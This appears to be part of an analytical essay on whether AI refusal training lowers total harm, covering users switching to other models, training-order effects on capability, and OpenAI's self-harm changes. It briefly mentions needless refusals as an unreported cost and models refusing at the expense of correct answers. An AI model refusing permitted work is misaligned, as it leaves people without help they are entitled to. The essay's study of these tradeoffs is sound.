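Someone whose request a model refuses can try a competitor's model or download an open-weight model, which anyone can run and modify. Suppose a developer's model starts to refuse 1,000 harmful requests a week that it used to answer. If 40% of those requests go to an open-weight model instead, and it answers 90% of them, people still get 360 harmful answers a week, which offsets 36% of the reduction. The offset would be more than 100% if nearly everyone switched to a system that gave better help. In both cases, the developer's own records would show 1,000 fewer harmful answers a week.

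Neither OpenAI's before-and-after figures nor the incident databases track people from one system to another, so they can't show whether harm moved elsewhere offsets the reduction fully, partly or not at all. Researchers could recruit people who agree to share their use of every chatbot, and check what they do after a refusal. This would work better for medical or legal questions than for crime, since few criminals would volunteer. Similarly, Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because attackers don't disclose what they are doing and failed attacks go unreported.

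People have alternatives to ChatGPT. Mengesha and colleagues report that OpenAI's share of chatbot users fell from around 80% to around 60% over 2024 and 2025. Most of that shift probably had nothing to do with refusals, but it means that a before-and-after comparison on ChatGPT alone covers a shrinking share of chatbot use. A developer can also move users to a safer model within the same product, as OpenAI did when it sent sensitive ChatGPT conversations to one.

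### When safety training changes other behaviour

Training a model to refuse can damage its other abilities, and whether it does may depend on the order of training. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained open models both to refuse harmful requests and to decline questions they couldn't answer. When the safety training came first, the models often refused harmful requests but became substantially less capable and gave fewer correct answers. When it came second, they learned both kinds of refusal without a large loss of ability. A wrong answer about a drug dose can hurt someone, so training in the worse order could cancel part of the benefit of refusing harmful requests.

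The best measurement from a released product comes from OpenAI's comparison of forecasts with live traffic. Sexual content rose from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, which offset about four fifths of the fall in the number of flagged replies in the other eight forbidden categories. The two models differed in many ways, so these figures don't show that the safety training caused the rise.

Side effects can also be good. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, the researchers trained the model only on political requests, but it also gave fewer unsafe replies on other subjects. A narrow improvement may therefore understate the total benefit.

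### A narrow fix that probably helped

OpenAI's work on suicide and self-harm is a good candidate for a narrow fix that lowered total harm. The category covers perhaps 1.2 million people a week, and the worst outcome is death. OpenAI trained the model to keep talking supportively and to point people to professional help, which gives them less reason to leave for another chatbot than a flat refusal would. The failure rate in live use fell by an estimated 65%, and the figures for psychosis and emotional reliance also improved.

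Suppose again that bad advice on self-harm accounts for 10% of a chatbot's total harm, and that harm in this category falls in proportion to the failure rate. A 65% cut in failures then removes 6.5% of the total, and all other harm would have to rise by more than 7% to cancel it. OpenAI reported no such rise, but it published no figures on needless refusals or other harms alongside this update. The 6.5% estimate could be too high if most of the replies that improved were only slightly wrong before.

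The growth in use does not weaken this argument. By the clinicians' smaller figure, weekly failures at the end of 2025 were about 1.4 times the January level, but they would have been 2.8 times that level at GPT-4o's failure rate.

The same argument is weaker for a model that refuses more requests for help with hacking. Attackers have a strong reason to look for another system, and a few successful attacks may cause most of the damage. If the most capable attackers are the ones who switch, a developer could halve the number of hacking requests its model answers and still prevent very little harm.
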